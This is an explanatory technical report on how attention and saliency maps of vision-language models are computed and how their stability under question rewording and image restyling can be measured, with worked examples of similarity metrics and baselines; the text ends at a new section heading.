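# Stability of saliency and attention maps under question rephrasing and image style change

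## What do saliency and attention maps show, and why should they stay the same?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and produces either text or a score for how well the image and text match. One common use is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about an image. The answer alone does not show which part of the image the model used, or whether it used the image at all, so researchers draw heatmaps over the image. An attention map colours each region by the weight that the model's attention layers give it. A saliency map colours each region by its estimated importance to the output, usually calculated from gradients or by masking parts of the image.

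Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a red chair beside a table and asked, "What colour is the chair?" It answers "red". Ideally, the map is bright on the chair and dim on the table, the floor and the wall.

If we reword the question as "Which colour does the chair have?", the scene and the evidence stay the same, and the answer is still a single colour word. The bright area should therefore stay on the chair. The exact values may change a little because the model has received different words, but the new wording gives no reason for the map to move to the table.

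Another rephrasing is "Is the chair red?" The evidence is still the colour of the chair, so the map should highlight the same location. But the answer changes from "red" to "yes", so the map explains a different score and its overall strength can reasonably differ.

If the question stays the same but the photograph is redrawn as a sketch, the chair is still in the same place, which is a reason for the map to stay the same. But a pencil sketch may lose the red, and then the picture no longer shows the chair's color and the map has no correct region to highlight. A painting that keeps the red avoids this problem, as does a question that a sketch can still answer, such as "What stands beside the table?"

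The first change is a paraphrase, which rewords the question but keeps its meaning and the form of the answer. The yes/no version is a reframing, which asks about the same visual fact in a new question format. "Is the chair red or blue?" is also a reframing, since it supplies the options. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) stress the distinction between paraphrasing and reframing because earlier work on sensitivity to wording mostly held the format fixed, and they consider a change of format the stronger intervention. The sketch is a restyling, which changes the look of an image but keeps its objects and layout.

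### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which the vision encoder cuts the image into patches 14 pixels square and computes a vector for each. The connecting network combines the vectors of each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector of the size the language model uses for words. This vector is an image token, and it represents a square of 28 by 28 pixels. The language model then handles it like any other token embedding in its context, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes.

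In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a single matrix as the connecting part of LLaVA, an early and very simple version. The image tokens are $H = W \cdot Z$, where $Z$ holds the encoder's features for the image and $W$ is the matrix, which training adjusts until the language model can use $H$. The model generates its answer one token at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the image, the question and the answer so far. In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) call this design early fusion, because image and text enter the language model as one sequence. The less common alternative, deep fusion, feeds the image in through separate cross-attention layers.

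Three details of this pipeline matter for anyone comparing maps.

The grid is coarse, and its resolution differs between models. Gemma 3 resizes an image to 896 by 896 pixels, computes 4,096 patch vectors and averages them down to 256 image tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each cell of a Gemma 3 map therefore covers 56 by 56 pixels, an area that can contain a whole chair leg. Qwen2.5-VL would make 1,024 tokens from an image of the same size.

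An image token also carries information from outside its own square of pixels. In Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, four layers let every patch attend to every other patch, so the token at the table's position may contain information about the chair before the language model runs. This makes brightness on the table hard to interpret. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer design that takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them directly to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. A method that only follows attention from the first layer upwards does not account for these added features.

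The order of the sequence also matters, because each position in a language model of this kind attends only to earlier positions. If the image comes before the question, the vectors at the image positions are the same for every question, and rewording the question can change only what later positions take from them. Restyling the image, by contrast, changes the image tokens themselves.

### Maps from attention weights

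An attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions open to it and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

$$W = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of a key vector. The output at each position is the weighted sum of the value vectors, using those weights. Every layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

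A raw attention map for the chair question shows the attention weights from the position where the model produces "red" to the image tokens, averaged over the heads of one layer and laid out on the image grid. A cell of 0.02 means that 2% of that position's attention weight in that layer went to that token. How much the token contributed also depends on its value vector, which is why Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, object to explanations that use the weights alone.

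Attention weights add up to one over the whole sequence, image and text together. Adding four answer options to a question makes the text longer, so the image's total weight can fall even if the relative weights within the image stay the same.

Raw attention has a second weakness, which concerns depth. By the upper layers each position has already absorbed information from many others, and the weight on a position is no longer a weight on the patch or word that started there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a repair. A transformer layer adds its attention output to its input (the residual connection), so they mix the attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiply the layers together:

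$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

$W^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. Each entry of the final $R$ sums the contributions of all paths from one input token to one output position. Say the answer position gives a weight of 0.6 to the word "chair" in the second layer, and "chair" gave 0.5 to a patch of red wood in the first. That path contributes $(0.5 \times 0.6) \times (0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.075$, which a map of the second layer's raw weights would miss. If attention weights were proportions of information passed along, each number in a rollout map would be the share of an output position that traces back to an image token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as propagation through attention only and does not claim that it follows the exact evolution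 of the hidden states.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared the words' ranking by this effect with their ranking by attention. The rank correlation for raw attention was −0.11 in the third layer and 0.29 in the last, where rollout reached 0.71. This is a large gain, but on a small model and one narrow task. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared attention with input gradients, the correlations were close to zero for both rollout (0.13) and raw attention (0.09).

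They also warned that rollout needs an adjustment for models that generate text, because all later positions can attend to the early ones, which therefore accumulate weight regardless of their content. For VLMs, Fan and colleagues rescale the weights by the size of each token's receptive field, then make each row sum to one again before multiplying the attention matrices. A patch's position can distort the map in other ways. *AtMan* (2023) reports large artefacts on the last two image patches in a generative model, which may also be an effect of the mask that hides later positions.

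Rollout doesn't use the output scores, so in the chair example it gives the same map for "red" and "brown" at the same answer position. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also notes this limitation for image classifiers.

### Maps from gradients

A gradient measures how much an output score would change if some internal number changed slightly. Gradient methods therefore start from a chosen score, such as the score for the word "red".

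Grad-CAM is the best known of them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, the older type of image model, whose last layers hold a stack of small grids called feature maps. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map and $y$ for the score. The method first averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get one weight per map, and then adds up the maps under those weights:

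$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map keeps only regions that raise the answer's score and drops those that lower it. A cell is bright when features that raise the score are strongly active there. The original paper used networks with a 14 by 14 grid and applied the method to VQA from the beginning. The score $y$ can be for either an answer or an object class.

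Transformers have no such stack of feature maps, but they have attention matrices, and the same idea carries over. Chefer and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, discard negative products, and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix and is updated layer by layer. This rule applies to models that process image and text as one sequence; models with cross-attention need extra rules. In a classifier, the map comes from the row of $R$ for the token used for classification. In a VLM that generates text, the natural counterpart is the row for the position that produces the answer. The result, called gradient-weighted relevancy, resembles rollout with the heads reweighted, so that a head with no influence on "red" drops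 out of the average. The values have no natural unit, so cells can be compared within one map, but a value of 0.3 does not mean thirty per cent of anything.

A generated answer may have many tokens, so someone must choose which number the gradient should explain. Dong and Crisan add up the highest score at each position of the sequence. This is convenient, but a question with more words adds more terms to the sum, so rewording it changes the quantity that the gradient explains as well as the input. They also found that maps from the same input can differ. For one model and a question about a pie chart of smartphone sales, the map for the word "approximate" highlighted the pie's diameter in layer 9, shifted towards text in layer 11, and highlighted the correct wedge by layer 13. Comparing maps across two wordings therefore requires fixing the layer and token first. A word that occurs in only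 one wording has no counterpart in the other, so the position just before the answer is the safer choice.

### Maps from masking

Masking methods hide part of the image, run the model again and record how the score changes, without using the model's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and noted the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face but left a ball visible, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball". For the chair, a region's occlusion score is the probability of "red" for the full photograph minus the probability with that region hidden.

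Such a score measures whether a region is necessary given everything else in view, so it can miss regions that carry redundant information. If the back and the seat of the chair are both red, the model can still answer from one when the other is hidden. Both can then score near zero, even though the answer depends entirely on the chair.

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), hides many regions at once. It draws random coarse masks, enlarges and shifts them, and runs the model on each masked image. With $f$ for the score, $I$ for the image and $M$ for a mask, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

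$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\right] \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) confirms this for masks that are strictly on or off. Some masks hide the chair's back and seat together, so the map marks the chair as important.

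Suppose the VLM would answer "red" with probability 0.8 whatever the picture showed. Every pixel would then score about 0.8, which here means no influence on the answer, so the map should be flat. A program that stretches each map over the full range of colours would turn sampling noise into bright and dark patches, and two such maps would differ only because of that noise.

Masking methods change the image itself, so they give more direct evidence of what the output depends on than attention weights do. However, the masked images are strange, and Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval window onto a blank canvas may push a classifier towards "balloon". Masking is also slow. According to *AnswerMap* (2026), an 8-by-8 occlusion map takes 65 model runs and a RISE map takes 4,000 to 8,000. *AnswerMap* instead shows the model single rows and columns of the image, asks whether each contains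 the thing in question, and multiplies the two "yes" probabilities where a row and a column cross. This takes 16 runs for the same grid, and the cells then measure sufficiency, meaning whether a strip of the image is enough on its own.

### Stability is a separate property

Each of these methods could produce a bright patch on the chair, but the patch would mean something different in each case. Map stability is the degree to which two or more maps agree when the input changes but the relevant evidence does not. This definition does not specify how to measure agreement.

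A map's stability is distinct from the accuracy of the model's answer. Dong and Crisan showed a model a bubble chart and asked which city's metro system has the most stations. The map was brightest on Shanghai, the correct answer, but the model answered "Beijing". The map could stay brightest on Shanghai however the question was reworded, while the answer stayed wrong.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map shows what the answer depended on. A map can be stable and cover the right object without being faithful. If a method painted the same blob in the middle of every image, its maps would be perfectly stable, and in most photographs of chairs the blob would land on the chair. A faithful map can also miss the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that may label a picture "car" because of the road. A map that highlights the road is then faithful, even though it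 misses the box that a person would draw around the car. Tests of faithfulness therefore change the image or the model.

A third property is visual reliance, the degree to which an answer depends on the image rather than on the text. A heatmap always has a brightest spot, even when the answer doesn't depend on the image. Dong and Crisan gave LLaVA-1.5 a bar chart that included the average internet speed in Japan and asked it for that number. The map linked words in the question to the matching words printed on the chart, but the answer seemed to them to come from the model's prior knowledge rather than from the chart.

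The word "saliency" also has another meaning. In research on human vision, and in related computer vision work, a saliency map predicts where people will look, and researchers test it against recordings of eye movements. A red chair in a grey room is salient in that sense whatever the question. The maps in this report estimate importance to a model's output, and agreement with human gaze doesn't prove that these estimates are correct. The two fields share some of their measures, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

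### The expectation as a premise

A map that shows what the answer depended on should stay the same after a harmless change, because the answer should depend on the evidence the question asks about, and a harmless change leaves that evidence where it was. Fan and colleagues state a version of this for reframing. Ideally, they say, the meaning of the question and the content of the image determine where attention goes, and the format of the question has no influence of its own.

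The premise is reasonable, but it can fail for reasons that don't indicate a fault in the model. Fan and colleagues themselves suggest that a model might find a yes/no question easier and need less attention to the image, without losing accuracy. The map may also have been unfaithful from the start, in which case whether it changes is uninformative. With restyled images, the second step of the argument needs checking picture by picture, because the style may have removed the evidence, as the pencil sketch removed the red.

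The premise therefore needs testing. Researchers have measured maps under rewording far more often than under restyling, so much of what we can conclude about sketches and paintings has to come from indirect evidence.

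## How is the stability of a map measured?

A test of map stability measures the similarity of two maps that should match. The researcher chooses two inputs that call for the same visual evidence, such as a question and its paraphrase, and checks that they do. The researcher then uses the same method to produce a map from each input, aligns the maps, puts them on the same scale and calculates how similar they are. The result is a single number, such as 0.98, which is hard to interpret without the scores that the same calculation gives for maps that should differ.

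Every step involves a choice, and a different choice can change the verdict from "stable" to "unstable" for the same model.

### Are the two inputs equivalent?

The simplest check on a rephrasing is whether it has the same answer as the original question, but this is not quite enough for maps. "What colour is the seat next to the table?" has the same answer as "What colour is the chair?", yet it also mentions the table, so its map can reasonably be brighter there.

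Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, had people write and check the rewordings for the VQA-Rephrasings dataset. They drew 40,504 questions, one per image, from an existing VQA dataset. First, people saw each question with its correct answer and wrote three rewordings that should keep that answer. People then compared each rewording with the original and marked it invalid if the two could have different answers or if the grammar was wrong. They flagged 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings (about 1%), which writers then replaced. Apart from grammar, the check covered only the answer, so the question about the seat next to the table would pass.

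A language model can do the same work more cheaply. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used GPT-4 to write five or six rewordings of each question about chest X-rays. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then checked each pair for two-way entailment, keeping a rewording only if both questions would have the same yes/no answer for every possible chest X-ray. "Is the heart severely enlarged?" and "Is the heart enlarged?" fail this test because a "yes" to the first implies a "yes" to the second, but not the reverse. This left 92,856 rewordings of 26,850 questions.

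Sadanandan and Behzadan also gave 500 pairs to a judge from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5, which agreed on 458 of them (91.6%). This suggests that the judging is consistent, but two language models can make the same mistake, and the paper lists the lack of formal human review as a limitation.

Neither check covers location. Fan and colleagues checked it because they compare attention maps. After GPT-5.1 reframed their questions, human raters judged whether the target object was still the same. A change from the colour of a cake to the colour of some candy counted as a failure. The target stayed the same in 96.9% of sampled conversions from open-ended to yes/no and in 95.4% of those from multiple choice to yes/no, with 100 samples of each. The map should therefore move in three to five of every hundred pairs, so even a perfect model would score slightly below perfect stability.

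For a restyled image, the corresponding check is to show people the new picture by itself and ask them the question. If they can't tell that the chair is red, the pair does not belong in the test. The objects also have to stay in place, or a box drawn around the chair in the photograph will no longer fit the chair in the painting.

### Lining the maps up

Rewording the question leaves the image unchanged, so each grid cell covers the same patch in both maps. A restyled image needs the same pixel dimensions as the original, because some models produce more tokens from a larger image, which would change the grid.

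For models that cut the image into crops, measuring stability also requires choosing which image tokens to include. LLaVA-OneVision encodes several crops along with the full picture, so the chair can appear twice in the token sequence. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) keeps only the tokens of the full picture for its attention analysis. This gives one grid per image but leaves out any attention to the crops.

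The next step is to put the maps on a common scale. One common method is to divide every cell by the map's total, which gives shares that add up to one. This removes any difference in how much attention the image received overall, so that difference has to be measured separately. Another is to rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which makes the whole scale depend on its brightest and dimmest cells.

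Two attention maps that are both spread almost evenly over an image overlap strongly, even though neither singles out any part of it. *Visual-Redundancy-Controlled Parallel Decoding for Diffusion-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and Meng, 2026) compares the maps of different words within one answer, where function words such as "and" or "of" often have nearly even maps. To correct for this false agreement, the paper subtracts $1/N$ from every cell of an $N$-cell map, sets negative values to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one.

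### Comparing the maps cell by cell

Suppose an image has four regions, and two wordings of a question give the maps

$$p = (0.70,\ 0.15,\ 0.10,\ 0.05), \qquad q = (0.70,\ 0.05,\ 0.10,\ 0.15).$$

The first region has 70% in both maps, while the second and fourth regions swap. Whether the maps count as the same depends on the measure.

**Cosine similarity** treats each map as an arrow in $N$ dimensions and measures the angle between them:

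$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}} = \frac{0.515}{0.525} \approx 0.98$$

The first region alone contributes 0.49 of the 0.515 in the numerator. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the brightest cells, so a change elsewhere barely affects the score. It also doesn't depend on overall strength, so halving every cell of one map doesn't change the score.

**Spearman correlation** replaces the values by their ranks. With $d_i$ for the difference between a cell's two ranks, and no ties,

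$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{4 \times 15} = 0.2$$

A rank-based score gives the dimmest cells as much weight as the brightest. In a real map with a thousand cells, most of them close to zero, the score can drop because cells that hardly matter change order. Ranking also discards the size of the differences between cells. Studies of human gaze have a similar problem with another rank-based measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which scores a map by how well its bright cells pick out the places where people looked. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) shows two maps with the same pattern but different strengths that receive the same AUC.

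**Top-k overlap** keeps only the $k$ brightest cells of each map, $T_k$, and divides the number of cells the two sets share by the number in either set (intersection over union):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_k = \frac{|T_k(p) \cap T_k(q)|}{|T_k(p) \cup T_k(q)|}$$

For $k=2$ the sets are regions 1 and 2 for the first map and regions 1 and 4 for the second, which gives an overlap of 1/3. For $k=1$ the overlap is perfect. The measure doesn't reflect anything below the cut-off or the order of the cells above it. If the cells on either side of the cut-off are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap them. The spread of attention can help in choosing $k$. *A-VL* (2024) found that 22.88% of the tokens received over 80% of the attention in LLaVA-1.5 7B on questions about text on book covers, so a cut-off at around a fifth of the cells would include most of the attention.

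**Euclidean distance** is the length of the difference between the maps:

$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2} \approx 0.14$$

Euclidean distance makes diffuse maps look more similar than they are. If one map of a 1,000-cell image spreads its attention evenly over the left half and another spreads it evenly over the right, the two don't overlap at all, but the distance between them is only 0.06. That is less than half the distance between the two maps above, which share 90% of their attention. Euclidean distances are therefore hard to compare across grids of different sizes, or between focused and blurred maps.

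**KL divergence** treats the maps as probability distributions and measures how badly $q$ stands in for $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \approx 0.11$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result (the example is an exception), so *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) combines the two directions into a symmetric version. Zeros are a larger problem. If $q$ is zero where $p$ is not, the divergence is infinite, so programs add a tiny constant, which then affects the score. The gaze benchmark in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) uses a constant of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$. With that constant, one empty cell that should hold 1% of the attention adds roughly 0.31, nearly three times the total for the example. Softmax weights are rarely exactly zero,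 but Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so KL divergence suits raw attention maps much better than Grad-CAM maps.

**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, comes from work on image quality. It slides a small window over both maps, compares means, variances and covariance inside it, and averages the results over all positions:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q + C_1)(2\sigma_{pq} + C_2)}{(\mu_p^2+\mu_q^2+C_1)(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2+C_2)}$$

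Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{pq}$ the covariance. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. They are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for images with values between 0 and 1, which can be much larger than the terms computed from an attention map. If a map with 1,024 cells adds up to one, its average cell is about 0.001, whose square is a hundred times smaller than $C_1$. SSIM is then close to 1 for almost any pair of diffuse maps. Stretching the maps to the full range first avoids this, but has the side effects mentioned above. The window size is also a problem, because the original window was 11 pixels wide and Gemma 3's whole grid is only 16 cells wide.

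Now remove the first region from both maps and rescale what is left:

| Measure | All four regions | Without the first region |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.2 | −1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| KL divergence (natural log) | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| SSIM (one window, constants set to zero) | 0.96 | −1 |

If the first region is the chair, the left column is the fair one, because the map stays on the evidence and the remaining 30% is background. But the first region may instead be an attention sink, a token that draws high attention although its content has little to do with the question. The right column would then be the fair one, because the sink would be bright for any question and the part of the map that responds to the question has reversed completely. We can't tell these cases apart from the two maps alone,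 but we can check whether the region stays bright in maps for other questions about the same image, as a sink would.

The correction that Yuan and colleagues use does not help here, because it removes an even background and this example needs a fixed bright spot removed. Subtracting 1/4 from every cell leaves only the first region in both maps, so they become identical.

None of the measures in the table accounts for how far the attention has moved. A shift from the chair's seat to the adjoining cell counts the same as a shift to the opposite corner of the room, though SSIM's window reduces this problem a little. The earth mover's distance does account for how far attention moves. It multiplies the amount of attention moved by the distance, and takes the smallest total that would turn one map into the other. In the example, 10% of the attention has to move from the second region to the fourth,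 so the score depends on how far apart they are. Bylinskii and colleagues note that this measure takes a lot of computation.

Because these measures have so many blind spots, it seems sensible to report more than one. *Visual explanation of black-box model* (2021) does this when comparing heatmaps with eye-tracking data, on the grounds that a claim is stronger when two different measures support it. The measures should have different weaknesses. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are both dominated by the brightest cells, so agreement between them adds little. Spearman correlation and top-k overlap would each detect something that cosine similarity misses.

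### Measures of a region

Region measures reduce each map to one number before comparing them. They suit VLMs well because researchers often care only whether attention stayed on a particular object, such as a chair.

Box attention is the share of attention inside an annotated box around the relevant object. With $a_j$ for the weight on image token $j$,

$$B = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{box}} a_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j}$$

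This version measures location only. Without the division, the score also falls when the model attends less to the whole image, so a drop is ambiguous unless the study also reports total attention to the image. Box attention doesn't detect shifts that stay inside the box or stay outside it. Large boxes also get high scores by default. *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* (Qi, Shang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for size by dividing box attention by the share of the image that the box covers, so a perfectly even map scores 1.

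The total attention on the image is the denominator above, $V = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j$. Fan and colleagues calculate it from attention rollout and call it visual energy. It measures how much weight goes to the image, but not where in the image that weight falls. If the sum runs over every token of the answer, "a red wooden chair" will get a higher total than "yes" because it is longer, so a comparison across question formats needs an average per token.

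Entropy measures how spread out a map is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one cell has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log N$, when all cells are equal. It doesn't depend on where the values are, so the two example maps, which contain the same four values in a different order, have the same entropy (0.91). A map's focus could therefore move from the chair to the window without changing the entropy.

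With more than two wordings, one can ask how much a region measure varies across them. Fan and colleagues use the coefficient of quartile variation,

$$\mathrm{CQV} = \frac{Q_3 - Q_1}{Q_3 + Q_1}$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted list. Suppose five wordings give box attention of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.30. The quartiles are 0.12 and 0.18, and the coefficient is 0.2. It has no unit, so the variation of box attention and that of visual energy are comparable. It also ignores extremes. If the lowest value fell from 0.10 to 0, meaning that one wording lost the chair altogether, the coefficient would still be 0.2. For a stability test that is a serious omission, and the worst case should appear beside it.

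### Layer, head and token

All these measures start from a map that has already been chosen. But a model with 28 layers and 28 heads per layer produces 784 raw attention maps for every position in the text, and the choice among them can determine the result.

The choice of layer has the most visible effect on measured stability. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Fan and colleagues found similar attention in the early layers for open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions of a question. The attention patterns diverged at around layers 12 to 22, where image and text information mix, and remained different in later layers. The maps would therefore look stable at layer 5, unstable at layer 20, and somewhere in between if averaged over all layers. *A-VL* reports that different layers of a model focus on different image tokens, so even two maps for the same wording can look unstable if they come from different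 layers.

Averaging over heads can hide changes in attention. For example, one head might put 90% of its attention on the chair and 10% on the table, while a second head does the opposite. If rephrasing the question swaps these weights, the averaged map is 50/50 for both wordings, and the similarity is perfect even though each head's attention has moved.

One option is to keep only the heads that attend strongly to the image. Qi and colleagues keep the top half in each layer, ranking the heads again for each input. This suits their goal of reducing false statements in generated text, but in a stability test, two wordings could select different heads, and the maps would then differ partly because of the selection. Choosing the heads once, on separate examples, avoids this.

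Heads that attend to the image do not necessarily influence the answer. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) plots each head's estimated contribution to the output against its attention to the image, for several models, and finds no significant correlation. A stability test restricted to these "visual" heads may therefore measure maps that have little effect on the answer.

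The choice of text token has a large effect too. Qi and colleagues asked about a known object in each of 1,000 photographs ("Is there a … in the image?") and made two maps per photograph. One averaged the attention from all the words of the question. The other used only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and counted only increases in attention from one token to the next, so a patch that was bright throughout contributed little. For the same model, the averaged maps scored 5.40 on size-corrected box attention, which measures focus on the object, and the maps of increases scored 11.92. The two methods also selected different heads, so not all of the gap comes from the words.

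The position just before the answer is still the safer choice for comparing maps across paraphrases, because an increase at one word also depends on the word before it.

A researcher with this much freedom could probably find one layer and head that make the map look stable and another that make it look unstable. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the method for computing the map before looking at the paraphrases, or by reporting the result for every layer.

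### What should the score be compared with?

A cosine similarity of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because attention maps have no negative values and even unrelated maps score well above zero. Two maps whose cells are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. For the four-region maps, randomly shuffling one of them gives 0.48 on average. Shuffling is usually the better baseline, because it keeps the original values and changes only their positions. Top-k overlap also has a chance level above zero, which for the top 2 of four regions averages 0.39, so the 1/3 in the example is slightly below chance.

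A random map is a weak control, though, because real maps resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the question, such as a tendency to highlight the centre or a particular corner. To measure this tendency, the researcher asks the same question about another image and compares the two maps. If maps for paraphrases score 0.98 and maps for different images score 0.95, most of the similarity comes from the model and the method.

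Research on human gaze shows how much these baselines matter. Bylinskii and colleagues compared several baseline maps with the recorded gaze of 39 people and averaged the results over 300 photographs. Their measures included histogram intersection, which adds up the smaller of the two maps' values in each cell, and Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean.

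| Baseline map | Histogram intersection | Pearson correlation | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's gaze | 0.38 | 0.53 | 6.19 |
| A blob in the centre | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Gaze map from another photograph | 0.34 | 0.20 | 6.12 |
| Completely even map | 0.33 | 0.00 | 2.09 |

One person's gaze on the right photograph ranks first of the four maps by Pearson correlation, below a central blob by histogram intersection, and last by KL divergence, below even a completely uniform map. KL divergence ranks it last because one person looks at only a small part of the photograph, and the measure heavily penalises the empty cells. The Pearson correlation of 0.20 for a gaze map from the *wrong* photograph reflects the habit just described. Maps of VLMs will have different baselines, so these values do not apply to them, but there is no reason to expect the measures to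 disagree less.

The most informative control is a different question about the same image. "What is lying on the floor?" should move the map away from the chair. If the map for this question resembles the original as closely as the paraphrase's map does, then the map doesn't respond to the question, and its stability under paraphrase is not evidence about the chair. This is also the control that exposes an attention sink. The two questions must have answers in different parts of the image, because "What is the chair made of?" should leave the map where it was.

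For methods that involve sampling, agreement between repeat runs on the same input sets the upper limit on the stability score. RISE draws random masks, so its maps differ slightly from run to run. If repeat runs agree at 0.90, a paraphrase that also scores 0.90 has had no measurable effect on the map. Raw attention and gradients involve no sampling and should repeat almost exactly. But if the model samples its answer, the text can differ between runs, and so can any map taken after the first generated word.

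These controls are still useful when someone else has chosen the measure. If paraphrases score 0.90, different questions 0.80 and repeat runs on identical input 0.95, the paraphrase score is two thirds of the way from the different-question score to the repeat-run score, which is more informative than 0.90 alone.

In *Attention-aware Multi-stroke Style Transfer*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2019) took 400 pairs of a photograph and its stylised version and compared the maps of the two pictures, using five of the measures in the study by Bylinskii and colleagues. The maps came from a program that predicts where people look, and no VLM or question was involved. The published results compare two versions of a style-transfer method and give no score for mismatched pairs. They can therefore show which version preserves the map better, but not how much of the agreement would also be found between any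 two pictures.

### Agreement between answers

Many studies of rewording never compare maps and measure only whether the answers hold up. Shah and colleagues defined a consensus score for this purpose. Take the $n$ wordings of one question and look at every possible subset of $k$ wordings. The score is the fraction of subsets in which the model answers all $k$ correctly:

$$CS(k) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{|Q'|=k} S(Q')$$

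$S(Q')$ is 1 if every answer in the subset $Q'$ is correct and 0 otherwise. If a model answers three of four wordings correctly, $CS(1)$ is 3/4, $CS(2)$ is 3/6, $CS(3)$ is 1/4 and $CS(4)$ is 0. For MUTAN, one of the models tested, the average $CS(k)$ fell from 56.68% at $k=1$ to 32.76% at $k=4$.

The consensus score mixes consistency with accuracy. A model that answers "brown" to all four wordings of the question about the red chair is perfectly consistent but scores zero. A model could also get full marks for two different answers, such as "red" and "maroon", because an answer counts as correct if it earns any credit under the standard VQA scoring, which compares it with the answers of several people.

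A flip rate measures consistency alone. Sadanandan and Behzadan say that a question flips if at least one paraphrase changes the model's yes/no answer:

$$\mathrm{Flip}(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M(p) \neq M(q) \text{ for some paraphrase } p \text{ of } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$M$ is the model's answer, and the flip rate is the average over all questions. But their main table gives rates *per paraphrase*, and the two can differ widely. If each of four paraphrases had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, the rate per paraphrase would be 10% and the rate per question 34%. The rate per question also grows with the number of paraphrases, which averages 2.7 in one part of PSF-Med and 4.0 in another. Flip rates from different studies are comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

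Both versions treat one wording as the original. A symmetric alternative measures the share of all pairs of wordings that give different results. On 500 questions, this share correlated at 0.94 with the flip rate and ranked the models in the same order, so the choice of original seems to matter little.

Agreement between answers is weak evidence of agreement between maps. An answer is only the highest-scoring option, so the map can change while the answer stays the same. When two options are almost tied, a tiny change in the map can come with a different answer. The answer may also depend little on the image, which Sadanandan and Behzadan suspect of some models with low flip rates. It therefore helps to report map similarity separately for pairs whose answers agree and pairs whose answers differ.

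When the answer changes from "red" to "brown", the two gradient maps are calculated from different scores. Calculating both maps for the word "red" removes that difference.

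## Do maps move when the question is reworded?

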